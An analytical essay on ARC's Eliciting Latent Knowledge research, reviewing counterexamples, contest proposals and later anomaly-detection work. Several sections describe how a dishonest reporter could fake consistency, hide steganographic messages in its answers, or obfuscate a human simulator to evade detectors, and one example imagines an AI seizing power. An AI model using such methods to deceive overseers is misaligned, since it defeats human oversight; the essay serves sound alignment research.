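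However, ARC offered the model of size 2*N* only as an example, and the breaker can use a larger one. A model of size 10⁶*N* would provide about three quarters of the total improvement, and running it 100 times would still take only a hundredth as long as translation. But a larger intermediate model has to fit inside the reporter, so the breaker also needs it to have a short description if engineers penalise length as well as time. The objector's question therefore weakens ARC's illustration more than its general strategy.

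ARC and the objector may also have been counting different things. Suppose people are wrong about 1,000 features, and the ten worst errors account for 90 percent of the penalty. An intermediate model that corrected only those ten would fix 1 percent of the errors but remove 90 percent of the penalty. "A small fraction" and "a large majority" would then both be correct. ARC's third reason amounts to a guess that a few errors cause most of the penalty.

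But ARC's own algorithm makes the pattern less useful to the cheat. Christiano and colleagues say it would be better to choose the checks adversarially than at random, by looking for those the reporter is likely to fail. Such a search would soon move from the ten features the cheat has dealt with to the others. The cheat would be safe only if the remaining errors were small, or if people couldn't notice the features that cause them. The breaker can insist that the second condition holds for the most dangerous plans, because a plan may lead to undetectable tampering through steps that no person understands. Those plans can be rare in training and still be the ones the vault's search selects later.

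#### A cheat that sometimes has to translate

The objector then suggested that ARC might have in mind a different reporter, one that would use the intermediate model when that model understood everything relevant and otherwise translate from the predictor. The objector saw three difficulties for the breaker.

This reporter needs a quick way to tell whether the intermediate model understands a situation. The objector was willing to assume, as a worst case, that it has one, but wanted to know whether ARC was making that assumption.

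Second, the cheat may have to translate even when the current input is easy. To find out what people get wrong about *X*, it samples other inputs with that feature, and some of these may be hard. If 2 percent are hard, a sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. If every hard input requires translation, the cheat saves no time. But the cheat only needs the direction of people's error. If it ignored the hard inputs, its estimate of how often the diamond looks safe would change by about two percentage points at most, which is too little to hide the difference between 2 percent and 50 percent. This difficulty is therefore serious only when the hard inputs cause most of the discrepancy.

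Third, if the intermediate model understands the situation, reporting what it believes would be quicker than faking correlations. Training should then produce a reporter that passes on the intermediate model's knowledge in easy cases and translates in hard ones, which the objector thought would be acceptable.

The third difficulty is the most damaging, because the breaker's own intermediate model becomes a source of honest answers. It must know enough about tampering to correct people's mistakes, so its beliefs about the diamond are better than a person's, and a speed penalty favours stating them directly. The breaker can reply that a plan that fools both people and the intermediate model would still look like an easy case, so the reporter would not translate. But this failure is narrower than ARC's original one, and the reporter would contain a direct translator, which was enough to satisfy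 Christiano and colleagues for the speed penalty.

The objector had the stronger case. ARC gave a plausible explanation of why a small model might correct most of the penalty, but it had no calculation and could not say that its counterexample would survive an ideal check. In the report, Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage. They add that before concluding that a method fails, they would want to write out both the checks and the cheat and verify that the cheat gets a low loss, which they had not done.

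This isn't a win for the builder, because ARC's rules require the builder to supply a method, and nobody had written down the ideal check that the objector asked about. In the report, Christiano and colleagues say that even a simple check on which the honest reporter scored perfectly would not be enough, because they did not know how to turn it into a training algorithm.

### Asking why a reporter is consistent

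If a bad reporter can look as consistent as an honest one, engineers might still be able to tell them apart by asking why each is consistent. ARC was more excited about this idea in 2021 than about any other approach to ELK.

People expect that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A predictor that forecasts well should contain something corresponding to this regularity. In a very simple network, one neuron might represent the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another its presence at 11, with a strong connection between them. A translator that reads these neurons is consistent because of that connection, while a human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that fits the footage and human expectations. A cheating model that had learned to fake correlations would be consistent because of what it had learned about the checks.

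Training would then look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and penalise reasons that are complicated or depend more on the reporter than on the predictor. Faked correlations would no longer be enough, because the checks would explain them, not the diamond. But Christiano and colleagues could not say exactly what a reason is, so there was no training method for a breaker to attack. The definitions they considered included a short way of verifying that a reporter is consistent, and a chain of small relationships inside the network that together explain a larger one.

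## Outside proposals and the extra assumptions needed to defeat them

Outsiders also proposed training methods to ARC, first in a few informal suggestions in late 2021 and then in a prize contest in early 2022. The contest is relevant to whether the counterexamples were realistic because ARC awarded a prize if it had to assume something new about the world to defeat a proposal.

### Sensors, experiments and near misses

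The early suggestions came from David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell, the four researchers Christiano replied to. They hoped an AI that fools one sensor might not fool another, and that plans for hidden tampering might resemble plans for tampering that people can see.

The simplest suggestion was to hold back some sensors. Engineers would never train the predictor to forecast these sensors, but people would check them before labelling a case. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, answered that the reporter might detect the extra sensors or infer their positions from people's past behaviour. It could then forecast all the readings and report what a person would conclude from them. This counterexample requires only a slightly better human simulator, without any exotic technology.

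In a more ambitious version, a model learns to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, and people then ask it about many sensors that nobody has built. Christiano's first worry was that the model trains only on real sensors. If it can distinguish imaginary sensors from real ones, it may respond as if something odd had happened to the data, and its prediction could be anything.

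In the extreme form of his second worry, the army of tiny machines fakes the result of every test. In the milder form, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. It would have tampered with the imaginary sensor too, so a model that gives the tampered reading is arguably answering correctly.

The milder story works against any sensor that the AI can find and disable in time, but not against one that records the AI's approach. An early prizewinner made a similar objection to the tiny machines in a comment under the Alignment Research Center's contest post, arguing that a small enough sensor somewhere should detect them before they are all active. The prizewinner also thought that the range of possible sensors was finite and that a second AI could write instructions for building each one. The predictor would then forecast the result of following those instructions, which is a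 less peculiar task than imagining a sensor out of nowhere. Both of Christiano's stories need the early steps of the tampering to look innocent, and making the later steps more ordinary does not support that assumption.

People could also run experiments after a plan has finished. If the diamond only seems safe, another AI might help the owner build an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. Christiano replied that the tampering might extend to the equipment that performs the experiment or records its result. A builder could require people to use the same sensors and motors as the AI, so that corrupting them would also cripple the AI. But the AI may have built other tools by then, or it may hide the information it needs inside a harmless-looking video.

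An experiment could also do the tampering itself and then "reveal" it in a vault where nothing had been wrong. One remedy is to trust only short experiments, since exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than creating new tampering. Christiano supposed that if an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering, exposing it takes *N* steps. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes ten, and the remedy works. In an untouched vault, an experiment needs just over 100 steps to create tampering and reveal it, so exposing real tampering takes about as long once the AI has spent 1,100 steps. After 1,300 steps, exposure takes 120, and the tampered vault looks safer than the untouched one. The example is quite ordinary, since it assumes only that evidence becomes harder to recover the longer someone works at burying it.

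The last of the early suggestions is to examine slight variations on an AI's plan. An AI that makes a camera show a diamond must somehow specify the picture. A slightly different plan might make the camera show something impossible, which would warn people about the original plan too.

Christiano's extreme counterexample uses a hash, a short code that changes unpredictably when any part of the data changes. The AI's first action is to install a device that cuts power to its motors unless the hash of its next 50,000 actions matches a stored value. If anyone changes action 34,279 to produce a visible version of the tampering, the device cuts the power and no tampering occurs. In the milder case, the surroundings are chaotic enough that a change at step 17 affects what is possible at step 140, so a different ending requires different preparation from the start.

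Chaos is a much weaker obstacle than the device. It makes a slightly changed plan fail if all the other actions stay fixed, but an AI that adjusts to events could still carry out the visible version of the plan, and a person might recognise what the two versions had in common. A search that improves plans through small changes would also seldom find one that every small change ruins, so the danger comes mainly from a planner that can design the whole sequence at once.

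Christiano's broader worry was that hidden and visible tampering might resemble each other only in terms that make sense to an AI. This requires an ontology mismatch, but not chaos or a hash. The list of features for contest entrants still included the strong conclusion that some plans for undetectable tampering resemble detectable tampering in no way that people could understand.

### What a prize meant

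Under the rules of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a proposal earned at least $5,000 if the breaker would have "to specify something new about the test case". It could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it and either found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. ARC offered intermediate sums for promising ideas it already knew, or for new counterexamples. Once ARC had published a counterexample in the comments, later entries had to survive it too. ARC also paid a total of $11,000 for suggestions made before the contest, and entries also had to survive the counterexamples to those suggestions.

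The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) reports that 25 people sent in 30 proposals and eight of them shared $70,000. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board. Karnofsky had encouraged others to enter in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), even though it describes the game as getting an AI to tell the truth "in a contrived hypothetical situation".

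The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had also considered. ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgments and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It warned against concluding that an idea had little value because it didn't win a prize.

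A prize shows that ARC needed another assumption, but not how unlikely that assumption was. Adding an assumption multiplies the probability of the case by the probability of the new assumption given the others. If the new assumption is 99 percent likely, the case is almost as probable as before, but if it is 1 percent likely, the case becomes a hundred times less probable. ARC didn't estimate the probability of the existing assumptions or of the new ones. Its list also allowed several differences between the predictor and people to be "arbitrarily large", so a counterexample could need a far bigger difference than before and still count as using no new assumption.

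### Random answers and scrambled simulators

Some proposals failed for ordinary reasons. One was to train the reporter in a simulated world, where engineers know where the diamond is and can label even the cases that would fool a viewer. ARC replied that it is prohibitively difficult to build a wide range of simulations close enough to reality. If a learned model generates the simulation, engineers face the original problem again when they try to find out what is true inside it. Another proposal was to select reporters that agree with each other, which helps only if some of them are already honest.

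Other entrants tried to exploit the fact that the human simulator's answers don't depend on anything hidden from the footage. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's reporter is a human simulator with randomness added. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible given the footage. Suppose people know that one calm-looking scene in 900 hides a theft. The random reporter and the translator both answer "gone" in one calm-looking scene out of 900, so a reward for variety would score them equally, even though only the translator gives that answer in the right scenes. The randomness takes little extra code or time, so ARC needed only its existing assumption that simulation is much simpler and faster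 than translation. The best proposals of this type received honorable mentions.

Another group of entrants tried to detect the human model inside the reporter. One method trains a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalises the reporter if the second network succeeds. Another measures how much engineers must alter the reporter to make it predict people well. Both methods need a test of predicting people that an honest reporter wouldn't pass just by answering well. ARC suggested asking how people would answer when they are unsure, or how unsure they would be, because the training set leaves such cases out.

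Here the bad reporter is a scrambled human simulator. ARC pointed to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but reveals essentially nothing useful about how it works. Training a general predictor of people from scratch would be easier than turning the scrambled simulator into one. ARC again gave honorable mentions, because the scrambled simulator would still be simpler and faster than a translator if the unscrambled one had a large enough advantage.

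A reader of the results objected that the gap in computation between simulation and translation would have to be enormous. In a 2017 test, a scrambled version of a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones took 23.5 minutes to produce and filled 11.6 gigabytes. A scrambled version of a standard encryption function was estimated to need 18 million gigabytes and about 272 years for a single run. ARC answered that scrambling should multiply the computation by a constant, so the counterexample would still work if the gap were large enough. It also thought that far simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals, because people already struggle to interpret networks that nobody has tried to make obscure.

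The reader accepted this as a counterexample under the rules but expected the interpreter to succeed in practice. The reader reasoned that one part of a network has to produce activity that another part can use, so a second network should be able to learn to use it too. ARC agreed that gradient descent could learn this, but replied that the proposals also require undoing the scrambling to be simpler than getting from a translator to a simulator.

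ARC is right that defeating the proposal takes no new kind of assumption, but its verdict of "nothing new" leaves out how large the assumption must be. A constant factor makes no difference if the breaker can make the gap between translation and simulation as large as they like. But if scrambling makes a program a million times longer, translation must be more than a million times longer than simulation, and it is hard to see where that much length would come from for a narrow question about one diamond.

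### Messages hidden in the answers

Random answers carry no useful information, so many entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another AI. In the most common version, an auxiliary model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's internal state. In other versions, it forecasts later observations, or attacks or defends the sensors. The reporter gets more reward when the auxiliary model does better. The proposal is most plausible if the auxiliary model has limited computing power, because then it cannot work backwards from random-looking answers to the state that produced them.

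A dishonest reporter can help the auxiliary model through steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking answer. If 20 places in an answer each allow two equally natural wordings, the choice of wording carries 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. The reporter can also encode a message in its answers to questions that people cannot answer. If there are 1,000 such questions, and the true answer to each is independently "yes" 90 percent of the time, the true answers carry about 470 bits in total. Arbitrary answers can carry 1,000 bits, so a made-up code may give the auxiliary model more information than the truth would.

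ARC considered channels like these essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to entries that the channels could defeat. Better entries closed these channels, some by removing variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers. Others required answers to different questions to fit together, so a reporter could no longer make up each answer separately.

The reporter now has to hide its message in the choice of a whole world that people would find believable. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter can describe anything on the dark side of the moon without contradicting its account of the vault. Engineers can avoid such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open many details about the vault, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter may therefore use the answer that matters most as part of its code.

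ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It had to imagine cases in which an easy code existed despite the consistency checks, which it called a substantive additional pessimistic assumption. Entries that forced ARC to make this assumption won prizes and were by far the largest winning group.

The assumption is more plausible than the moon example suggests, because one free detail can carry a bit and the two models learn their code together. It is still restrictive, because a checker who compares answers about footprints, locks, weights and air pressure leaves fewer details free. The reporter then has to find a believable world that also encodes the message, and searching for such a world could easily take longer than telling the truth.

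One entrant objected that hidden messages were irrelevant to their method, which never rewarded informative answers. In this method, a model learns to generate the predictor's internal state *z* from a question *Q* and its correct answer *A*. To answer a new question, engineers choose the answer with the highest value of *P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*), which is the answer that best accounts for the state they found. The entrant argued that a penalty on computation would count against a dishonest model, because it would have to work out every situation in which a person might answer "diamond", while an honest model goes directly from the word to the predictor's representation of a diamond.

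ARC at first misread the proposal. After a long exchange, it agreed that this version looked more promising than proposals that hidden messages defeat. It still worried that the model might gain too little from using a yes-or-no answer, which supplies at most one bit about an internal state that may take billions of bits to describe. ARC also sketched a counterexample like the careful robber, in which the model generates the tampering before it generates the diamond and then stops trusting the answer. It acknowledged that the sketch was not yet formal and that this proposal seemed somewhat harder to defeat than the earlier ones.

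Another reader feared that the model would connect the answer "diamond" both to a real diamond and to a picture of one. The entrant thought this would be tolerable, because an AI that tried to make the answer "yes" would then protect both. But the model could answer wrongly if the diamond were stolen and the picture still showed it. Suppose the picture makes "yes" a million times more probable than "no", and the missing diamond makes it a thousand times less probable. If the model treats these as independent evidence, the combined evidence still favors "yes" by a factor of a thousand. If the two factors were exchanged, the model would report the theft. Neither the entrant nor ARC had a way to tell which would happen.

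### Internal states that jump

Suppose a robber hides a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, and raises it faster on each attempt, first in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up entirely between two frames of the video. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe" because a viewer can no longer see the screen move.

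Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter be required to be continuous. In the simplest form that ARC discussed, engineers find pairs of nearby internal states *z* and *z*′ and penalise the reporter for the difference between its answers *r*(*z*) and *r*(*z*′). They can focus on questions where people expect gradual change, such as the position of an object. The penalty needs no labels, so it also applies to cases that nobody can judge.

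ARC's counterexample is a predictor whose internal states do not change smoothly with the world. It might describe the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes the sentence only slightly but may change the facts a lot. The translator's answers would then change abruptly, and a simulator's might change less abruptly. A builder could try to get a smoother representation from the predictor, but ARC was not sure that one always exists. ARC added that even a smooth change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where the ball is a few seconds later.

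This assumption seems moderate. Gradient descent relies on small changes in a network having measurable effects on its output, and a predictor that tracks positions may well store them smoothly. A network can also use smoothly varying numbers to store sharp distinctions, as any language model does when it handles the word "not". But the breaker also has to show that the penalty would not be lower for the translator than for the simulator, which has its own jumps wherever tampering becomes invisible. ARC described a predictor for which the translator's penalty might not be lower, but had no general argument that this would happen.

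### A new way of predicting

Engineers could also train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, and a reporter for each, to avoid facing a huge, alien predictor all at once. They would penalise the difference between one reporter and the next instead of the size of the final one. Translation may be the easiest way to report on the first, very simple predictor. After that, a small adjustment to an honest reporter should always incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that this resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system that becomes honest early in training will stay honest.

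An example with invented numbers shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose the final translator takes 5,000 bits and the human simulator takes 2,000. An ordinary length penalty favours the simulator. But if the predictor grows in 100 equal steps, each step adds only 50 bits to the translator, while switching to the simulator would take 2,000, so a penalty on added length favours the honest translator at every step.

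ARC's counterexample requires a large step. The predictor might discover a second way of predicting the world, as someone who had understood the Game of Life through individual cells might start to think in terms of moving objects. It could introduce the new method gradually, by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one little weight at first. The translator cannot adapt gradually, because it needs a complete translation of the new method before it can use that method at all. If the translation takes more than 2,000 bits, adding a human simulator takes fewer bits. The resulting reporter may answer honestly about facts that the predictor stores in the old way and simulate a person for the rest.

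A builder can hope that the predictor would learn to translate between its old and new methods, which would give the reporter a translation to use. ARC answered that the predictor might improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the new method. ARC therefore added the assumptions that the predictor acquires the new method as a whole and that translating between the two methods isn't worthwhile. It awarded prizes to several proposals of this type.

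The proposal fails only if a single step is harder to translate than the entire human model. Many easy steps that add up to a long translation are not enough. This counterexample therefore requires much more than the one against an ordinary length penalty. A reader of the results suggested making the proposal even harder to defeat by translating each predictor's internal state into that of the one before, with only the simplest predictor reporting to people. A dishonest translation would then simulate a predictor almost as capable as the current one, which is a better mistake than simulating a person. The reader conceded that a sudden jump in ability could still break the chain of translations.

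### Interventions and borrowed reasoning

The AI researcher Abram Demski won a prize for proposing to test a reporter by changing the predictor. Engineers ask the reporter a question and then choose a different answer, such as that the diamond is in the hallway. They make the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that leads the reporter to give the new answer, and rerun the later parts of the computation. A person then judges whether the reporter's other answers make sense. For example, if the diamond is in the hallway, the reporter should say that the pedestal is empty.

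The bad reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor, which ARC called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has changed it, the reporter interprets the change as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is in the hallway", and simulates a person who supposes that. Changing the signal is easier than realistically moving a diamond inside the predictor, so the search for the smallest change selects the signal change.

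Engineers could rule this out if they knew where the predictor stores each fact, since they could restrict each answer to information from that place. ARC assumed that they might not know. A predictor that keeps a list of claims may store a given fact wherever there is room, depending on which other claims it recorded first. This is plausible for a large network, and it also defeats related proposals that let the reporter read only a few fixed parts of the predictor.

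Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) describes essentially the same cheat and points out that the bad reporter looks in the same place whatever the question, while an honest one should look in different places for different facts. Demski asked whether this difference could help repair the proposal but did not work out how. The idea is promising because the breaker assumes both that facts move around inside the predictor and that the signal stays in one place, and these assumptions are in tension. The breaker would probably reply with a signal that also moves, which would require a more complicated reporter.

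Another proposal gives the predictor an incentive to be honest. Partway through a forecast, the predictor hands its picture of the situation to a second AI that reasons in human concepts, and uses the result to finish the forecast. If the reporter only simulates a person, the predictor has already done that work and gains nothing by handing it over. ARC replied that the predictor could find a more useful task for the second AI. It might describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and say that everything depends on the output. The second AI would do the calculation and learn nothing about the real vault. The scenario sounds fanciful, but it rests on the familiar danger that an AI will use a tool in whatever way helps it most.

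### Compression

ARC was least sure of its answer to proposals that compress the predictor's state. A separate model shortens the state to a summary *Z*, from which a reporter must answer a large set of questions *S*. Engineers keep *Z* as short as possible, or penalise *Z* if another AI can use it to reconstruct the footage. Without the footage, it should be hard for a reporter to work out what a viewer would believe, but *Z* should still contain the facts needed for honest answers.

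The breaker moves the human simulator into the compressor. Before discarding the footage, the compressor computes what a person would believe about every question in *S* and encodes those beliefs as briefly as possible. Nobody can recover anything else from *Z*, so the summary passes both tests, but it contains every mistake a person would make. It can be shorter than an honest summary because it leaves out every detail of the predictor's state that would mean nothing to people.

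The difficulty is the amount of computation, because the most direct version has to consider every possible world. If *S* contains 100 yes-or-no questions that could each go either way, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of answers. ARC wrote that it was "not clear whether this counterexample is actually computationally feasible", and that compression seemed to make a bad reporter's job harder. In some settings there are tricks for finding a nearly optimal code with little computation, and ARC had to assume that one was available here. It awarded prizes to Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and to an entrant who signed as "P". In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

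This counterexample nearly fails under ARC's rules. If no easily computed code exists, the dishonest compressor is as impossible as the perfect human simulator that ARC had ruled out. The counterexample still counted because ARC left it to the builder to prove that no such code exists, and no entrant had done so.

### A reporter with only borderline failures

Demski's essay also proposes a reporter designed to limit what a counterexample could look like. It answers a question *X* with *P*ᴴ(*X* | *trace*), where *P*ᴴ is what people would believe after thinking for as long as they liked, with perfect reasoning, and the trace is a complete record of the predictor's computation. If some cleverer reporter existed and people could find good reasons to trust it, their reasoning would already have taken its answers into account. The only failures left would be what Demski calls philosophically borderline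 cases, in which the predictor "knows" something but no argument could show that this supposed knowledge tracks the truth.

Demski admits that the proposal is a bit absurd, since it amounts to telling people to think as well as possible. It also ignores ARC's limit on computation, but it separates counterexamples that depend on that limit from any that would still work without it. A commenter on the essay goes further, arguing from a pragmatist theory that takes knowledge to be roughly whatever scientists would eventually agree on. On that theory, a predictor cannot know things beyond human science, so counterexamples that assume it can are wrong in principle.

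Most of ARC's counterexamples do not require knowledge of that kind, because ARC expected that people could eventually understand the hidden facts. A pragmatist can therefore accept that the predictor knows about the theft. The dispute is then again about whether people could find out within the budget.

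## Was any defeated proposal brought back?

Developers have used a proposal that ARC defeated, without repairing it, because the case ARC imagined does not arise in the models they have. A defeated proposal could also come back if someone showed that the counterexample was impossible, or repaired the proposal so that the counterexample no longer applied, but neither has clearly happened.

Nobody appears to have published a proof that any of ARC's ELK counterexamples is impossible. The best candidates for such a proof were the counterexamples ARC itself doubted, such as the dishonest compressor, which might need too much computation, and the reporter that fakes consistency by consulting an intermediate model. Whether either is possible is still an open question. If anything, the theorems of Friedl and colleagues strengthen the breaker's position, because they imply that feedback on behaviour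 alone cannot guarantee honesty.

### Attempts at repair

Many contest entries tried to repair ideas that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already rejected. In its prize results, ARC described counterexamples to families of proposals that included about 90 percent of the entries.

One repair addressed a flaw in training a reporter on labels from a series of ever stronger evaluators. The reporter might simulate a stronger evaluator whom a clever plan could still fool. To prevent this, engineers could attach a number *n* to each label to show which evaluator gave it. When *n* = 3, the reporter must reproduce the third evaluator's mistakes, so it can no longer get a perfect score by simulating one strong evaluator throughout. After training, the engineers would ask for the answer at a very high *n*, where the evaluators' judgements should have converged on the truth.

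ARC replied that the simplest way to fit such labels is probably to model the process that produced them. If the highest number in training is 100, the reporter has to infer what a label numbered 1,000,000 would mean. It might infer that someone had made a mistake, and its answer could then be anything. This counterexample works even without an alien predictor, as long as the reporter treats an unfamiliar number as a clue about where the data came from, which a good statistical model might well do.

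### What ARC left open in 2021

ARC did not regard all the methods in its report as finished. It still had hopes for the suggestion that people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, which goes by the name of imitative generalization. The method has three steps:

1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
2. Train a model to forecast what a person, with AI assistants, would predict after making a given change.
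3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions.

The search is for the change *c* that maximizes the sum of log *p*ᴴ(*y* | *x*, *c*) over the training data, where *p*ᴴ(*y* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that a person who has made change *c* gives to outcome *y* in case *x*.

Christiano and colleagues explain the purpose of imitative generalization with a deliberately silly example. An AI called Cakey learns to bake increasingly delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. Instead of training Cakey, imitative generalization would search for instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. People would then gain Cakey's knowledge without creating an AI that wants high ratings. An ontology mismatch defeated the method, because the most useful instruction might be "Run this physics simulation,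 it's great", which people could follow without learning what the simulation contains.

ARC hoped to get around the mismatch by combining imitative generalization with penalties on computation. It already hoped that, under such penalties, even a bad reporter would contain a direct translator mixed with shortcuts. But engineers would not know the shortcuts in advance, because they depend on the particular predictor and data. ARC therefore proposed that a person, with AI help, do the reporter's job and try to get the best possible score under the penalty. A search would find the information that most improved the person's score, which should include the translator. The same person would then use that information to answer truthfully rather than to score well.

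The proposal works only if the search is at least as good as gradient descent at finding ways to score well. ARC thought a person's background knowledge ought to help. But the search has to present each shortcut in a form a person can use, and that may take more computation than leaving it inside a network. The proposal depends on much the same comparison as AI-assisted science did, and ARC had no new argument about which would do better.

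The other open idea was to shorten the translator by giving it only a few facts about each concept and searching for a definition that fits them. Combined with the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, this might make the predictor and translator together shorter than the predictor and human simulator together. Machine learning could also be used to find a restriction that keeps the search from finding the simulator, but Christiano and colleagues admitted that this was little reassurance, since nobody knew whether one existed.

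Neither idea seems to have led to a published training method.

#### The odds, and what followed

ARC was optimistic in December 2021. It had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that preferred the direct translator. By the time it published, it believed that several of its techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem, and it was no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. He also gave a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

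ARC's picture changed within the year because ARC changed its approach. It had hoped the game would lead to either a method ready for experiments or a case that showed ELK to be impossible, and it had neither. When something given a 25 percent chance doesn't happen, that is weak evidence that the forecaster was too hopeful. The 50 percent estimate remains untested, because nobody has published a worst-case solution or a proof that none exists.

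### Looking for the normal reason

ARC's approach after the contest grew out of its idea of asking why a reporter is consistent. In the report, Christiano and colleagues had sketched a way to weigh such reasons as evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the predictor and people model the same reality and that the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. Engineers would compare the probability of finding a given reason for consistency if *H* is true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. If the odds on *H* were one to a million beforehand and the reason is ten million times more likely under *H*, the odds become ten to one in favour. A human simulator's consistency would not raise the odds in this way, because it searches for consistent stories and would find them whether or not *H* was true.

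The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes a simple case in which scientists watch two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal of the grid. Each cell is alive 0.1 percent of the time. If they were independent, B would come alive exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01 percent, a hundred times as often. They suspect that some unknown object travels from A to B, and call it a glider. The model they then train to predict the two cells turns out to work by simulating the whole grid.

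A search through the model for an explanation might find this argument. The five cells of a glider appear by chance at a given place about 0.004 percent of the time. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so if nothing is in the way, it passes A and reaches B 100 steps later. This argument accounts for less than half of the observed coincidences, but it predicts 40 times as many as independence does. It can also be used to test new cases, by checking whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear.

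Suppose gliders cause 99.99 percent of the correlation, and a different pattern, the acorn, causes the rest. The scientists want a detector that ignores acorns. ARC first hoped that the simplest argument covering most of the correlation would leave acorns out. It thought this worked better than its other ways of choosing a reporter, but did not think it always worked, so it stopped concentrating on it. ARC then proposed to look for any argument that explains at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in training but does not cover the new case, and to treat the case as suspect if one exists. An argument that mentions only gliders meets the threshold, so every acorn is flagged.

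#### From reporters to alarms

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano applied the same idea to the vault. Engineers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They find an explanation inside the predictor for why it keeps appearing, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Given a new plan, they ask whether the diamond will appear for the same reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, even an atom-for-atom copy, between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

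Let *f*(*x*) be some property of the predictor's output on input *x*, such as the probability it assigns to the diamond appearing. For a new input *x*\*, engineers want to know how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the average of *f* comes from the causes that make *f* vary in training. ARC calls this task mechanistic anomaly detection.

The change of task removes some of the ways the breaker could construct a counterexample. An alarm doesn't have to express the predictor's knowledge in human terms, so engineers don't need to choose between a direct translator and a human simulator. They still need training cases without successful tampering, a definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not have, and a way to find explanations, which Christiano thought might be impossible by any method. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* concedes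 that the plan "effectively requires interpretability progress". ARC had rejected the proposal to reward recognisable neurons partly because it depended on advances that its author could not specify. ARC's own plan now depended on such advances too, although ARC presented it as a research programme, not a finished method.

An alarm is also less useful than an honest reporter. In the glider example, a machine that fires a stream of gliders sets off the alarm even though the gliders are real, because they did not form by chance as the ones in training did. ARC said a detector with this fault could be useful but would not solve ELK.

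ARC also found a worse problem. Any new case has some property that was rare in training, such as cell 33,004 being alive. An argument that covers only cases without that property still explains nearly all of the training data, but it doesn't cover the new case. The alarm would therefore go off on every new case. ARC hoped to exclude such arguments because of their structure, since the extra condition contributes nothing to the explanation, but it had not shown how.

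In the same post, Christiano made a concession about realistic cases. One of his suggested experiments is a small grid world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras, rocks of various colours and weights, and a robber who wakes after 200 steps. He expected that "simply training a distinguisher should work" there, because the translator is simple in so small a world and he saw very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn. This is close to the first method ARC rejected, which was to train on labelled cases and hope that the result carries over. Christiano's reasoning depends on the world being small, so it does not answer the original counterexample.

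In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of anomaly detector on trained models that behave differently in different contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the techniques may suit low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

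#### An old suggestion in a new form

To tell tampering from harmless surprises, ARC returned to an idea it had once answered with a counterexample. David Matolcsi, who worked there as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI's plan really defends the diamond and engineers delete half of its actions, the predictor may forecast a theft, but every camera will show it. If the plan involves tampering, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Engineers could therefore test many partial versions of a plan and reject it if any version leads to contradictory camera images.

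This proposal closely resembles the earlier suggestion to examine slight variations on a plan. Christiano's counterexample to the earlier suggestion was a device that cuts the power if anyone changes the plan. The same device also defeats the new version if engineers delete physical actions from the plan, because no tampering then takes place.

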